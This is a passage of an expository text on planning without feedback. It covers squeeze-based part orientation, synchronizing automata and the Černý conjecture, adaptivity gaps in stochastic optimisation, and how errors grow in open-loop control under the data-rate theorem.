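Let T be the period of the squeeze function, so that s(θ + T) = s(θ) + T, and suppose the algorithm has reached a range of width h. It can continue if a squeeze narrows some range of width h to less than h, that is, if s(θ + h) − s(θ) < h for some θ. Goldberg integrates the difference over one period:

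∫₀ᵀ [s(θ + h) − s(θ) − h] dθ = 0.

Integrating s(θ + h) from 0 to T is the same as integrating s from h to T + h. Compared with the integral of s from 0 to T, this adds the stretch from T to T + h and drops the stretch from 0 to h. The function is exactly T higher on the added stretch than on the dropped one, so the difference is hT. The last term subtracts hT, so the whole integral is zero.

A quantity that averages zero is either negative somewhere or zero everywhere. If it is negative somewhere, a squeeze narrows the range that starts there to less than h. The algorithm can extend that range to the edge of its last step without changing the outcomes, which gives a range wider than h. If the quantity is zero everywhere, h is a period and the plan is complete. A polygon has finitely many steps, so the widening must end.

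The algorithm can consider only unbroken ranges of orientations without missing a solution, because a squeeze never changes the order of orientations around the circle. If a plan brings two orientations together, it also brings together all the orientations on an arc between them. The resulting plan uses the fewest possible squeezes, because the algorithm takes the widest range available at every stage.

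For a polygon with n sides, the number of steps grows in proportion to n and the number of ranges in proportion to n². Sorting the ranges takes most of the time, so the running time is O(n² log n). Goldberg's program handled each of hundreds of shapes in well under a second on an early 1990s workstation.

Goldberg proved that the number of squeezes grows at most in proportion to n², and conjectured that it grows only in proportion to n. Chen and Ierardi (1995) proved the conjecture in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts*, showing that a plan needs at most 2n − 1 steps and that this bound is tight.

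Their method is easiest to see with a single jaw that pushes the part. Each resting orientation has a tipping angle. If the jaw turns by less than this angle, its next push returns the part to the same rest, and if it turns further, the part moves on to the next one. The robot finds the orientation with the largest tipping angle, then repeatedly turns the jaw by slightly less than that angle and pushes. A part in the chosen orientation returns to it every time. From any other orientation the part moves on, until it reaches the chosen one and stays there. (Ties between orientations need extra steps.)

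Only nearly circular polygons need many actions. Van der Stappen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of pushes needed, which depends on how elongated the part is, regardless of how many sides it has. If the part fits snugly in a box 1.5 times as long as it is wide, 75 pushes are enough. Fewer than 50 are enough at a ratio of 2, and fewer than 30 at 3.5. The limit also applies to parts with curved edges, and most parts would need far fewer pushes than the limit.

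### What symmetry rules out

Turning the gripper by 180° only swaps its two identical jaws, so two copies of a part that start 180° apart will still be 180° apart after any sequence of squeezes. Any plan made of squeezes therefore leaves an irregular part with two possible final orientations.

Symmetry in the part shortens the period further. An equilateral triangle has a period of 60°, so it has six possible final orientations. Because the triangle looks the same after a 120° turn, only two of these can be told apart by eye, one pointing up and one pointing down. A square has a period of 90° and four final orientations, which all look alike.

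The jaws also touch only the part's outline. Suppose a square plate has a small hole near one corner, and the next machine needs that corner at the top left. Squeezing can line up the plate's sides, but its effect is the same wherever the hole is. The same obstacle stopped the robot in the ring of cells. Unlike the moves in the ring, squeezes merge many orientations, but they never merge two that are a full period apart.

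A different action can overcome this limit, though more computing time cannot. Goldberg considers a *push-grasp*, in which one jaw pushes the part some distance before the other closes. During the push, the part turns, bringing its centre of mass closer to the pushing jaw. For an irregular part, this behaviour repeats only when the starting orientation changes by a full turn, so pushing distinguishes orientations that squeezing alone cannot. For a part shaped like the outline of a house, three push-grasps at 0°, 72° and 135° leave a single final orientation.

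### From the proof to the factory floor

Goldberg proves his result for a simplified gripper and part. Each of the main simplifications can fail on a real machine:

| Assumption | How it fails | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The jaws have no friction | The part can jam at an angle, wedged between two corners | Mount one jaw on a bearing so that it slides with the part |
| Both jaws touch the part at the same moment | One jaw nearly always arrives first and pushes | Plan with push-grasps |
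| Only one part is between the jaws | Parts often arrive in a heap and get in each other's way | Separate them with another machine |
| The motion is slow | A fast jaw can knock the part past its predicted orientation | Close the jaws gently |
| The part is a flat, rigid polygon | Many parts have curved edges, varying thickness or some give | Extend the model, or settle the part on a known face beforehand |

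Production can be fast even when the jaws are slow. Goldberg suggests setting up a row of grippers, each fixed at one angle of the plan, so that a finished part comes off the end after every squeeze. A fixed plan suits this arrangement because every part needs the same actions in the same order.

Goldberg tried push-grasp plans for two parts, using one robot at Carnegie Mellon University and another at the University of Southern California. The plans worked as predicted in almost all trials. In the others, the part did not settle during the push. He suspects the push was too short or the calculated centre of mass was slightly wrong.

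These plans are more robust than the tray programs partly because they depend on few physical details. A part's exact path across a table depends on microscopic variations in the surface, but Matthew Mason showed that the direction it rotates when pushed depends only on where its centre of mass is. A planner can therefore predict where the part will come to rest without predicting its path.

Soft parts are harder to orient without sensors than rigid ones. Kristek and Shell (2012), in *Orienting Deformable Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, used a sweeping wall and a cheap robot arm to orient six thin parts made of four materials. The wall closes just far enough to buckle the part if it lies in its widest stable orientation. The arm then makes the motions that would push a buckled part to a corner, pick it up and put it down in the goal orientation. If the part lay in a narrower orientation,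 it has not buckled, and these motions are meant not to disturb it. The robots repeat the routine for each narrower width in turn. In the model this plan works from every starting orientation, but on the real machines it worked in 80 per cent of 192 trials. In analysing the failures, Kristek and Shell stress the need for low friction.

Earlier "sensorless" grippers used a pressure switch to stop the jaws. The switch provides a small amount of feedback, but it only ends a squeeze and doesn't affect the angle of the next one. A pneumatic gripper can work without the switch, because the part stops the jaws when the air pressure can't push them any further.

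A planner can rely on high friction instead of low friction. Erdmann, Mason and Vanecek (1993), in *Mechanical Parts Orienting*, planned for a solid with n flat faces on a tilting table. They assumed infinite friction, so the solid never slides but rolls over its edges from one face to the next. Their planner runs in O(n³) time and produces a number of tilts proportional to n. It is designed to leave as little uncertainty as possible, because a plan guaranteed to remove all of it does not always exist.

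Whether a sequence of actions can orient a part without sensors depends on the device as well as the part. Fences fixed across a conveyor belt turn parts that slide along them, and van der Stappen and colleagues proved that every polygonal part has a sequence of fences that orients it. They also studied a finger that pulls a part from the inside by a raised rim. Some parts with hollows in their outline have no sequence of pulls that orients them.

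Chen and Ierardi show that a fixed series of squeezes can identify which of several known parts a gripper is holding, if the gripper can measure the distance between its closed jaws. Squeezing without this measurement cannot identify the part. The plan is still open-loop because the gripper does not adjust its actions to the measurements, and the length of the series grows only linearly.

### Reset sequences

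The tray, the gripper and the corridor all pose the same mathematical problem. According to Goldberg, Balas Natarajan was the first to state it for parts feeders. The problem assumes a finite set of states and some actions, each with one outcome in each state, and asks whether any sequence of actions leads from every state to the same final state. Such a sequence is called a reset sequence, and mathematicians call a system *synchronizing* if it has one. An agent with a reset sequence can carry it out first and then follow an ordinary plan from the final state, provided the goal is reachable from there.

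Fernau and Rystsov (2026), in *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata*, state that a system is synchronizing, meaning it has a reset sequence, if and only if for every two states some sequence of actions takes both to the same state. The condition is necessary because a reset sequence does this for every pair. It is also sufficient, because the agent can merge one pair, calculate which states remain possible, merge two of those, and repeat until only one is left. With n states this takes at most n − 1 rounds.

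A famous example by Jan Černý has four states, 0 to 3, arranged in a cycle. Action a moves every state one step round, so 0 goes to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0. Action b sends 3 to 0 and leaves the others where they are. The only pair that merges in one step is {0,3}, by action b. The pair {0,2} takes the longest:

{0,2} –a→ {1,3} –b→ {0,1} –a→ {1,2} –a→ {2,3} –a→ {0,3} –b→ {0}

This chain contains all six pairs of states, so every pair can merge and a reset sequence exists. The shortest one for the whole system is baaabaaab:

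{0,1,2,3} –b→ {0,1,2} –a→ {1,2,3} –a→ {0,2,3} –a→ {0,1,3} –b→ {0,1} –a→ {1,2} –a→ {2,3} –a→ {0,3} –b→ {0}

An agent that begins with no idea which of the four states it is in knows the answer for certain after nine steps.

Černý described a system of this kind for every number of states n. Its shortest reset sequence, given in *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025), has exactly (n − 1)² steps. The *Černý conjecture* is that no synchronizing system with n states needs more than that. The best proved limit, a result by Yaroslav Shitov, is about 0.1654n³ steps, according to Szykuła's *Synchronizing Automata* (2026). For a hundred states, the conjecture gives 9,801 steps and the proved limit about 165,000.

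An earlier general limit of (n³ − n)/6 − 1 stood for 33 years, and later work has improved only the constant in front of n³. For four states the earlier formula gives nine, so the conjecture holds there. In November 2026, Fernau and Rystsov still described the conjecture as open.

Mathematicians have had more success with special classes of system. In *Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes*, Chadha (2026) proved a limit for decoders, which divide a stream of letters into codewords. A decoder that has lost its place does not know where the current codeword began. A reset word is a sequence of letters that brings the decoder to a known place, wherever it started. With the codewords a, ba and bb, the single letter a is enough, because an a always completes a codeword. With aa, ab, ba and bb, no reset word exists because a decoder that is one letter out stays one letter out,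 just as opposite parts stay opposite between the jaws. Chadha shows that if a reset word exists and the longest codeword has k letters, then (k − 1)(4k − 5) letters are enough. When the longest codeword has ten letters, this limit is 315, and some such codes need 161. Chadha formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Systems as slow as Černý's appear to be rare. Szykuła reports a proof that a random system with n states and two actions almost always has a reset sequence no longer than a constant times √n log n, and in experiments the average length grows roughly as √n. For 10,000 states, √n is 100. Physical machines are not random systems, so these figures do not predict the length of a particular machine's reset sequence.

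An agent can also reset independent parts of a system together in few steps. Suppose two machines receive the same commands and each has its own reset sequence. Running one sequence and then the other resets both, because once a machine's state is certain, it stays certain whatever commands follow. Fernau and Rystsov use this to show that resetting the combined system never takes more steps than the sum of each machine's shortest reset sequence. Two machines of four states each have 16 joint states, for which the conjecture would allow 225 steps, but 18 are always enough.

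Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than checking whether any sequence exists. The best test for existence works backward from the pairs that merge in one step, and its running time grows with the number of actions times n². Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, as *On smallest synchronizing terms over constant alphabets* (2026) notes, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

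Merging states as early as possible can be a mistake, as Černý's four-state example shows. After baa the possible states are 0, 2 and 3, and the agent could take b at once to merge 0 with 3. That leaves {0,2}, which needs six more steps, for a total of ten. But {0,2,3} also needed only six more steps, so the early merge wasted a move. Having fewer possible states didn't help because the two that remained were too far apart.

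Squeezing avoids this difficulty because it preserves the order of orientations around the circle. Goldberg's algorithm can therefore measure progress by the width of a range of orientations instead of counting them, so it finds the shortest plan quickly. David Eppstein had earlier found a fast way to compute reset sequences for any system whose actions preserve such an order. He also proved that finding the shortest sequence is NP-complete when the actions don't preserve it.

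Knowing more about the starting state can make it harder to decide whether a plan exists. The pairwise test applies when the agent could start in any state. If the agent knows it starts in one of a smaller set of states, a plan may exist even when the whole system has no reset sequence, but deciding whether one does is PSPACE-complete. Checking pairs is no longer enough, because an action that merges two of the possible states may send a third to a state from which it can never join them.

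## Choosing the best plan when none is certain to work

When an agent's actions can fail at random, or its possible starting states never merge, there may be no conformant plan. The agent then has to find the plan most likely to succeed. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, looked for a plan whose probability of success exceeds a chosen threshold, rather than one that provably reaches the goal.

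### The value of a fixed plan

The usual model is an *unobservable Markov decision process*. It consists of a finite set of states, a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state, and a set of actions. For each action a, P_a(s, s′) is the probability that taking a in state s leads to state s′. The belief state b is now a probability distribution, and after action a the probability of state s′ becomes

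b_a(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P_a(s, s′).

The agent receives some reward for each action in each state, and the *value* of a plan is its average total reward. If all that matters is finishing in a goal state, the value is the total probability of the goal states in the final belief state.

Randomising cannot improve on the best fixed plan in this model. An agent that randomises is in effect picking a fixed plan at random, so its value is the average of those plans' values, weighted by their probabilities.

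The five-cell corridor had a six-move conformant plan because every move worked. Suppose instead that each move fails one time in ten and leaves the robot where it was. Starting from cell 5, a robot that makes four moves left has a 66 per cent chance of reaching cell 1. Six moves raise this to 98 per cent and eight to 99.96 per cent. Adding more moves can bring the probability as close to 100 per cent as required, because extra moves against the wall do no harm.

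The robot then has to move two cells away from the wall to reach the middle. Both moves succeed 81 per cent of the time. In 18 per cent of cases the robot stops one cell short, and in 1 per cent it never leaves the wall. Adding a third move right in case one fails would lower the chance of success, because it would carry the robot past the middle in 73 per cent of cases. No fixed plan does better than 81 per cent, because the robot can correct its accumulated error only at a wall, and the middle is two unreliable moves from either one.

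A robot that can see its position heads straight for the middle, repeats any move that fails, and stops when it arrives. It gets there within six attempts with a probability of 99.99 per cent. If the goal were an end cell, the blind robot would do almost as well, though it would need more moves.

### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors, each equally likely, and the agent never learns what it has found. If wrong doors do no harm and the agent may open k different doors, it succeeds with probability k/N. Its chance is therefore 1/N with one door, and it always succeeds if it may open all N.

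Trying the doors one after another works only if opening a wrong door doesn't ruin later attempts and later attempts don't undo a success. A blind agent needs the second condition because it doesn't know when it has won. Suppose that one of N doors is right, that opening any door shuts the others, and that the agent wins only if the right door is open at the end. Every mistake is reversible, so an agent with feedback always wins by stopping at the right door, but a blind agent's chance stays at 1/N however many doors it opens.

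Feedback after each action may not help when a wrong action can do permanent damage. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, the agent keeps the prize once it finds it, and each wrong door it opens has a one in ten chance of sealing all the rest. An agent that opens the doors in order finds the prize 65 per cent of the time. A report after each door would not raise that figure, because it would arrive after the damage. To do better, the agent would need to learn something about a door before opening it.

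### How hard it is to find the best gamble

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared how hard it is to find good plans of limited length when the problem description lists every state. With full observation, the problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. With partial observation, it is PSPACE-complete. With no observation, it is NP-complete, which means a planner can quickly check how good a proposed plan is, but no known method finds the best one quickly in all cases.

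For example, suppose a machine has one of a hundred equally likely faults, and a technician must set thirty switches before turning it on. Each fault is harmless if at least one of three particular switches is in a particular position. A plan's chance of success is the share of faults it makes harmless. Setting every switch by coin toss makes each fault harmless seven times in eight, so it succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time on average. The best plan could therefore improve on coin tosses by at most 12.5 percentage points. Finding it might take a very long search, because deciding whether any setting makes all hundred faults harmless is a version of satisfiability.

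*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) shows that with compact descriptions, even evaluating a given plan can be complete for PP, a class of problems that amount to asking whether most of an exponentially large number of cases come out a certain way. But an agent rarely needs to know a plan's exact chance of success. Simulating the plan 10,000 times gives that chance to within about one percentage point, provided the agent's model is right.

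Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that if plans may be of any length, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may always do slightly better, and that there is no general limit on how long a plan might need to be. In the unreliable corridor, for example, each extra move left at the start brings the robot's chance of success closer to 81 per cent, but no finite number of moves reaches it. In this case, a short calculation can still determine whether any plan exceeds a given threshold.

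The problem becomes decidable if the plan must succeed with certainty. The planner then only needs to track which states are possible, not their exact probabilities, so there are finitely many belief states to search. Limiting the length of plans also makes the problem decidable, even if the limit is exponentially large.

Neither result limits what a blind agent can achieve. When the problem is NP-complete, a more capable planner may still find better plans in many practical cases, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best. When the problem is undecidable, a planner that works through all plans in order of length, calculating the value of each, will eventually find one that beats the threshold if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever without being able to tell. Undecidability, like the EXPSPACE result, matters little to an agent that needs a short plan.

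### Adaptivity gaps

Even the best gamble may fall well short of what an agent with feedback could do. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, measure the shortfall with the *adaptivity gap*. For an instance I of some class of problems, let ADAPT(I) be the best expected value with feedback and NONADAPT(I) the best with a fixed plan. The gap for the class is

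sup_I ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I),

the largest ratio that any instance can produce or approach.

In the *stochastic knapsack* problem, an agent puts items of known value but uncertain size into a knapsack one at a time. It learns an item's size only by putting it in. The process ends when an item doesn't fit, and that item counts for nothing. The same problem arises when someone has a list of jobs of uncertain length and a fixed deadline. Dean and colleagues give an instance with three items of equal value, which translates into a ten-hour day as follows:

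| Job | Possible lengths |
|---|---|
| A | 2 or 6 hours, equally likely |
| B | 8 hours |
| C | 4 or 9 hours, equally likely |

The best fixed order finishes 1.5 jobs on average. For example, A followed by B always finishes A, but finishes B only if A took two hours. A worker who checks the clock after A can do better by choosing the next job based on the time left. If A took two hours, the worker chooses B, which exactly fills the day. If A took six, B cannot fit, so the worker chooses C, which fits half the time. This worker finishes 1.75 jobs on average, 7/6 as many as the best fixed order.

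Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds four, however many jobs there are and however their lengths vary, and they give a fast method for finding a fixed order that achieves at least a quarter of the adaptive value. The bound holds because feedback doesn't give the worker more time. If any job longer than a day is counted as one day, the jobs that an adaptive worker starts have a total expected length of at most two days on average, because they fill at most one day before the final job, which adds at most one more. A fixed list that favours jobs with a high value per expected hour can get a substantial part of the same value in the one day available.

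The adaptive worker in this comparison learns how long a job takes only by doing it. Suppose there are n jobs, each equally likely to take no time or slightly more than the whole day. A worker who knew the lengths in advance would finish about n/2 jobs. The adaptive worker finishes one on average, and so does a worker with a fixed list. As with the sealed doors, feedback doesn't help because it arrives too late, though information at the start would help a great deal.

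Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the lower limit on the gap from 1.25 to 1.37, so the gap is between 1.37 and 4. Acting blind can do more harm when an overrun forfeits everything the agent has collected, as when a drone's battery dies before it gets its samples home. The gap is then between 2 and 8.47. Checking the battery once can multiply the best blind result by up to 1.69.

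### Choosing what to inspect

In *stochastic probing*, an agent decides which of many uncertain things to inspect and then uses the best of what it finds. For instance, a robot with limited range might have to choose which sites to visit without knowing which hold anything worth collecting.

*Stochastic Optimization and Adaptivity Gaps using LPs* (Singla, 2020) gives an example with three boxes. Box 1 holds a prize of 24 with probability one half, box 2 holds a prize of 30 with probability one third, and box 3 always holds 12. The agent may open two boxes and keep the larger prize. Every pair chosen in advance is worth 18 on average. If the agent opens box 1 first, it can then open box 2 if it finds the 24 and box 3 if it finds nothing, which raises the average to 19. For problems of this kind, with any number of boxes, the best adaptive plan's average is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58,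 times that of the best choice made in advance.

Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, extend the idea to any *submodular* goal, meaning one with diminishing returns, where a new find adds no more to a large collection than to a small one. If extra finds never reduce the total value and each thing's condition is independent of the others, the gap is at most three, even with complicated restrictions on what the agent may inspect and in which order.

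Their proof also gives a blind agent a practical method. The agent first works out the adaptive plan it would follow with feedback. Wherever that plan calls for an observation, the agent draws a result at random, with the same probabilities as the real observation, and follows the corresponding branch. With the three boxes, it would toss a coin instead of looking inside box 1, then open box 2 on heads and box 3 on tails. Gupta and colleagues prove that a plan made this way achieves, on average, at least a third of the adaptive plan's value.

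Mathematicians know the exact gap between fixed and adaptive plans for a few simpler problems where the aim is to minimise effort. In one case from *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2026), an agent has a coin that always lands tails and a fair coin, and must flip until it has seen both a head and a tail. The best fixed sequence takes three flips on average. An adaptive agent starts with the fair coin. If it lands heads, one flip of the other coin is enough. Otherwise, the agent keeps flipping the fair coin until a head appears. This takes 2.5 flips on average. The ratio between the two averages is 1.2, the largest possible for any collection of coins.

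The largest ratio is exactly two for an inspector who must establish whether at least k of n components work, according to *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (2025). In the worst cases, some tests require almost no resources and indicate the likely result. An adaptive inspector then runs only the tests needed to confirm that result, while a fixed order has to allow for both results.

### When the gap has no limit

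In some problems, the advantage of feedback grows without limit as the problem gets larger. Gupta and colleagues describe one that amounts to building a machine that needs a working part of each of 100 kinds, when half of all parts are duds and the builder can buy only 400. A builder who can't test parts should buy four of each kind. Each kind then includes a working part with probability 15/16, but all 100 kinds do so with probability (15/16)^100, or about 0.16 per cent. A builder who tests each part on delivery can keep buying one kind until a part works, then move to the next. This takes about 200 parts on average, so 400 are almost certain to be enough. With 200 kinds and 800 parts, the chance of success without testing falls to about one in 400,000, while success with testing remains almost certain.

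The blind builder fails because the goal is all-or-nothing. If the machine's output were proportional to the number of kinds with a working part, four parts of each kind would give about 94 per cent of full output. Diminishing returns would hold, and the gap would be small.

The gap between plans that use feedback and plans that don't can also grow when each discovery changes where to look next. Suppose an explorer enters a system of tunnels with 100 levels of junctions, each leading to 100 further tunnels. Every tunnel holds a coin with probability 1/100. The explorer may look into all the tunnels leading off one route, but can keep only coins that lie along a single route. An explorer who looks before choosing each tunnel finds a coin at 63 per cent of junctions and collects about 63 on average. One who fixes the route in advance expects one coin along it and can gain at most one more from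 a side tunnel. With 200 levels, 200 tunnels per junction and a coin probability of 1/200, the expected total would double for the explorer who looks first but would still be at most two for the one who fixes the route.

Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, construct more complex systems of this kind, in which finds differ in value. They show that with n things to inspect, the gap between the adaptive agent and the best fixed plan grows roughly as the square of log n in the worst case. In their examples, the adaptive agent makes the most valuable choices first and then picks smaller ones to fit the results, while a fixed plan must commit to both at once.

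A third source of large gaps is the price of failed attempts. Suppose a firm pays 99 to start a job and receives 100 if it finishes by the deadline. Most jobs take almost no time, but one in a hundred uses up all the time remaining. A firm that checks the time stops after a long job, and with a hundred jobs available it expects a profit of 63. A firm that follows a fixed list starts one more job after a long one, pays 99 and gets nothing back. Its expected profit is exactly 1, however long its list is.

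In *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies*, Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025) prove that gaps in problems like this grow in proportion to the largest ratio of a job's cost to its profit, here 99. A little feedback removes most of the gap. If the agent keeps to a fixed order but can stop early, the gap grows only as the square root of the ratio. If it can also skip jobs for which too little time remains, its result is within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever the ratio.

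The gap also depends on how many separate limits the agent faces. According to an abstract that Microsoft published for a talk on joint work with Dean and Goemans, the gap can be as large as the square root of d when each item to be packed uses up some of d different resources. So an agent with a hundred resources could lose a factor of about ten by not watching them.

An agent that acts without feedback should do fairly well when partial success counts, each new find adds less than the last, and failures do little harm. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) makes part of this precise. It defines a ratio that measures how close a problem comes to having diminishing returns, even after some results have been observed, and uses it to bound how much better an agent could do with feedback.

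Most of the small gaps above also require independence. If one observation can reveal a lot about everything else, the gap can be very large. Suppose an agent may open two of N doors, and a note behind door 1 names the door with the prize. An agent that can read the note always wins, while a blind agent wins with probability 2/N, so with a thousand doors the gap is a factor of 500.

### Playing blind against an opponent

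An opponent may respond to the agent's plan, whereas the world in these problems doesn't, though it may be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose an agent plays a thousand rounds without seeing any results, against an opponent who sees them all. If the agent alternates heads and tails, the opponent will soon notice and win every round from then on. An opponent who knew the plan from the start would win all thousand.

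If the agent tosses a fair coin for each round, it wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does. Randomising didn't help when nothing was working against the agent, but it is the best protection against an opponent. The agent can also write down a thousand tosses beforehand and follow the list. The list is a fixed plan, but the agent will still win half the rounds on average as long as the opponent never reads it.

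The same reasoning applies to the N doors. A fixed choice wins with probability 1/N if the prize is equally likely to be behind any door. If someone who knows the agent's habits hides the prize, a fixed choice may never win, but a uniformly random one still wins with probability 1/N.

Random play is safe, but it gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent. If the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a player who wins by matching could learn this from feedback and win 70 per cent of the rounds by always showing heads, while a player who tosses a coin would still win half. Randomness also helps less in games such as chess, where a good move depends on what the opponent has just done.

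In some games a player benefits from letting the opponent see its plan. Suppose two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each must choose whether to go or wait. The first number in each cell is the result for driver 1, and the second is the result for driver 2:

| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 goes | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

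If neither driver can influence the other and both reason alike, each should go with probability one tenth. At that rate, going and waiting are equally good for the other driver, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. If driver 1 instead visibly locks the accelerator and covers the windscreen, driver 2 can wait and lose 1 or go and lose 10, so driver 2 waits and driver 1 gets 1.

The commitment works only if driver 2 sees it in time, believes it and can still respond. If both drivers lock their accelerators, they crash. Driver 1 gains by visibly giving up feedback, although free feedback can never hurt an agent whose surroundings don't react to it. If driver 2 knew that driver 1 could still see and brake, driver 2 could lock the accelerator first and force driver 1 to wait.

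## Estimating how long a fixed plan stays on course

In the corridor where one move in ten failed, the robot could clear its accumulated error only by pressing against a wall, and it had to cover the last two cells without doing so. Many tasks have much longer stretches without such correction. How far a fixed plan stays on course through them depends mostly on whether the system shrinks or magnifies small errors.

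### How errors grow

The simplest useful model describes the state with a single number, x:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here u(t) is the agent's action at step t, and w(t) is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one step to the next. The positive number a is the *growth factor*. A cup of coffee left in a room has a growth factor below 1, because the difference between its temperature and the room's shrinks every minute. A robot's position on an open floor has a growth factor of 1, because a robot that starts ten centimetres too far left stays that far off. A broom balanced on someone's palm has a growth factor above 1, because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

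An agent with a fixed plan can only predict the state. It starts with an estimate x̂(0) and calculates x̂(t+1) = a·x̂(t) + u(t). Subtracting this from the first equation gives the error in its prediction, e = x − x̂:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + w(t).

The action has dropped out, so every fixed plan leads to the same errors, and a cleverer choice of actions can't reduce them. (Walls and gripper jaws let an agent reduce its uncertainty because they act differently on different states, which this linear model leaves out.)

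Without noise, an initial error e(0) becomes aᵗ·e(0) after t steps. With noise, the variance V of the error follows the rule V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + σ². When a is 1, this gives V(t) = V(0) + tσ². Otherwise it gives

V(t) = a²ᵗ·V(0) + σ²·(a²ᵗ − 1)/(a² − 1).

If a is below 1, the first term fades away and the variance settles at σ²/(1 − a²). The table shows what happens over 49 steps:

| | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
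|---|---|---|---|
| Initial error of 1, no noise | 0.006 | 1 | 107 |
| Perfect start, noise with standard deviation 1 per step | 2.3 | 7 | 233 |
| Over a longer run | Stays near 2.3 | Grows as the square root of time | Grows exponentially |

The second row gives the standard deviation of the error. A fixed plan for the first system can run forever without its typical error growing.

In the last system, an error of 1 passes 100 after 49 steps. In general, an initial error e(0) reaches a limit L after ln(L/e(0))/ln a steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only about 24 steps, for a total of 73, and a further tenfold improvement raises the total to 97. With a measurement a million times more accurate than the original, the error passes 100 after 194 steps, about four times as long. In an unstable system, the time a fixed plan stays on course therefore grows only logarithmically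 with the accuracy of the initial measurement.

Better knowledge extends the time a fixed plan stays on course by much more when errors don't compound. On an open floor, for example, a robot with a compass ten times as accurate can drive ten times as far before it drifts the same distance sideways.

Noise limits the horizon however accurately the agent measures the starting state. When a is 1.1, noise with a standard deviation of σ per step eventually produces as much error as an initial error of about 2.2σ. If σ is 0.01 and the initial error is zero, the typical error passes 100 after 89 steps.

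A slightly wrong model has a similar effect. Suppose the growth factor is 1.1, the agent believes it is 1.09, and its plan is meant to hold x at 10. Each step then multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds another 0.1, so the error passes 100 after 49 steps, even with no noise and no initial error.

Running the same plan from two slightly different starts gives an estimate of a system's growth factor, a. If noise is small and the gap between the runs doubles in seven steps, a is about 1.1.

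### How little feedback an unstable system needs

A small amount of feedback can keep an unstable system under control indefinitely. Suppose the agent knows only that the state lies in an interval, and each step stretches that interval by a factor of a. With one bit of feedback, the agent can learn which half contains the state, so R bits at each step can divide the interval's width by 2^R. The width stays bounded only if 2^R exceeds a, so R must exceed log₂ a.

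The general version is the *data-rate theorem*. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit it to Nair and Evans. It covers linear systems that can drift in several independent directions, each with its own growth factor λᵢ. An agent can stabilise such a system over a digital link if and only if the link carries R bits per step, where

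R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the directions with |λᵢ| ≥ 1.

Stable directions add nothing to the sum. A system with growth factors of 1.1 and 1.5 needs about 0.72 bits per step, while the system with a single growth factor of 1.1 needs about 0.14. One bit every seven steps is enough for the second system, because the error grows by a factor of 1.95 in that time and one bit can halve it.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe how a controller can use such bits when the noise never exceeds some bound B. The controller knows that the state lies between −C and C. The sensor reports only whether the state is positive or negative, and the controller pushes it back by the amount that would bring the middle of the remaining half to zero. If a bit arrives at every step, the new limit is (a/2)·C + B, and repeating this brings the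 limit down to B/(1 − a/2). Applying the same method with fewer bits gives these limits for a = 1.1 and B = 1:

| Feedback | The state stays between |
|---|---|
| One bit every step | −2.2 and 2.2 |
| One bit every three steps | −9.9 and 9.9 |
| One bit every seven steps | −370 and 370 |
| None | No limit |

The theorem guarantees only that the state will not grow without bound, so an agent that has to stay close to its target needs more feedback than the minimum.

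Unbounded noise makes the problem harder because a large shock will eventually move the state outside the interval the controller relies on. Kostina and colleagues have the sensor occasionally use its bit to report whether the state is still inside the interval. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and searches ever larger intervals until it finds the state again. They prove that one bit per step is enough for any growth factor of at least 1 and less than 2, and remark that many realistic systems fall in this range.

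If there is no noise, an extra bit of initial precision halves the initial error, which adds about seven steps when a is 1.1, and a bit of feedback during execution adds the same number. To run for a thousand steps, though, an agent without feedback would need about 138 extra bits of initial precision, or 41 more decimal digits, and even slight noise would make most of those digits useless. An agent with feedback can collect the same bits one at a time from an ordinary sensor.

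Real links and sensors can raise the requirement. If a link corrupts a bit, the resulting error grows until the controller discovers the mistake. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure than the average rate, under which the chance that the controller is still wrong about an old bit must fall fast enough over time. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the sensor. If the sensor's readings carry less information about the unstable directions than the theorem's minimum, no method of processing them can keep the system bounded. Guaranteeing that the system can be kept bounded requires more than this minimum in the paper's theorem when the uncertainty left after each reading doesn't follow a bell curve.

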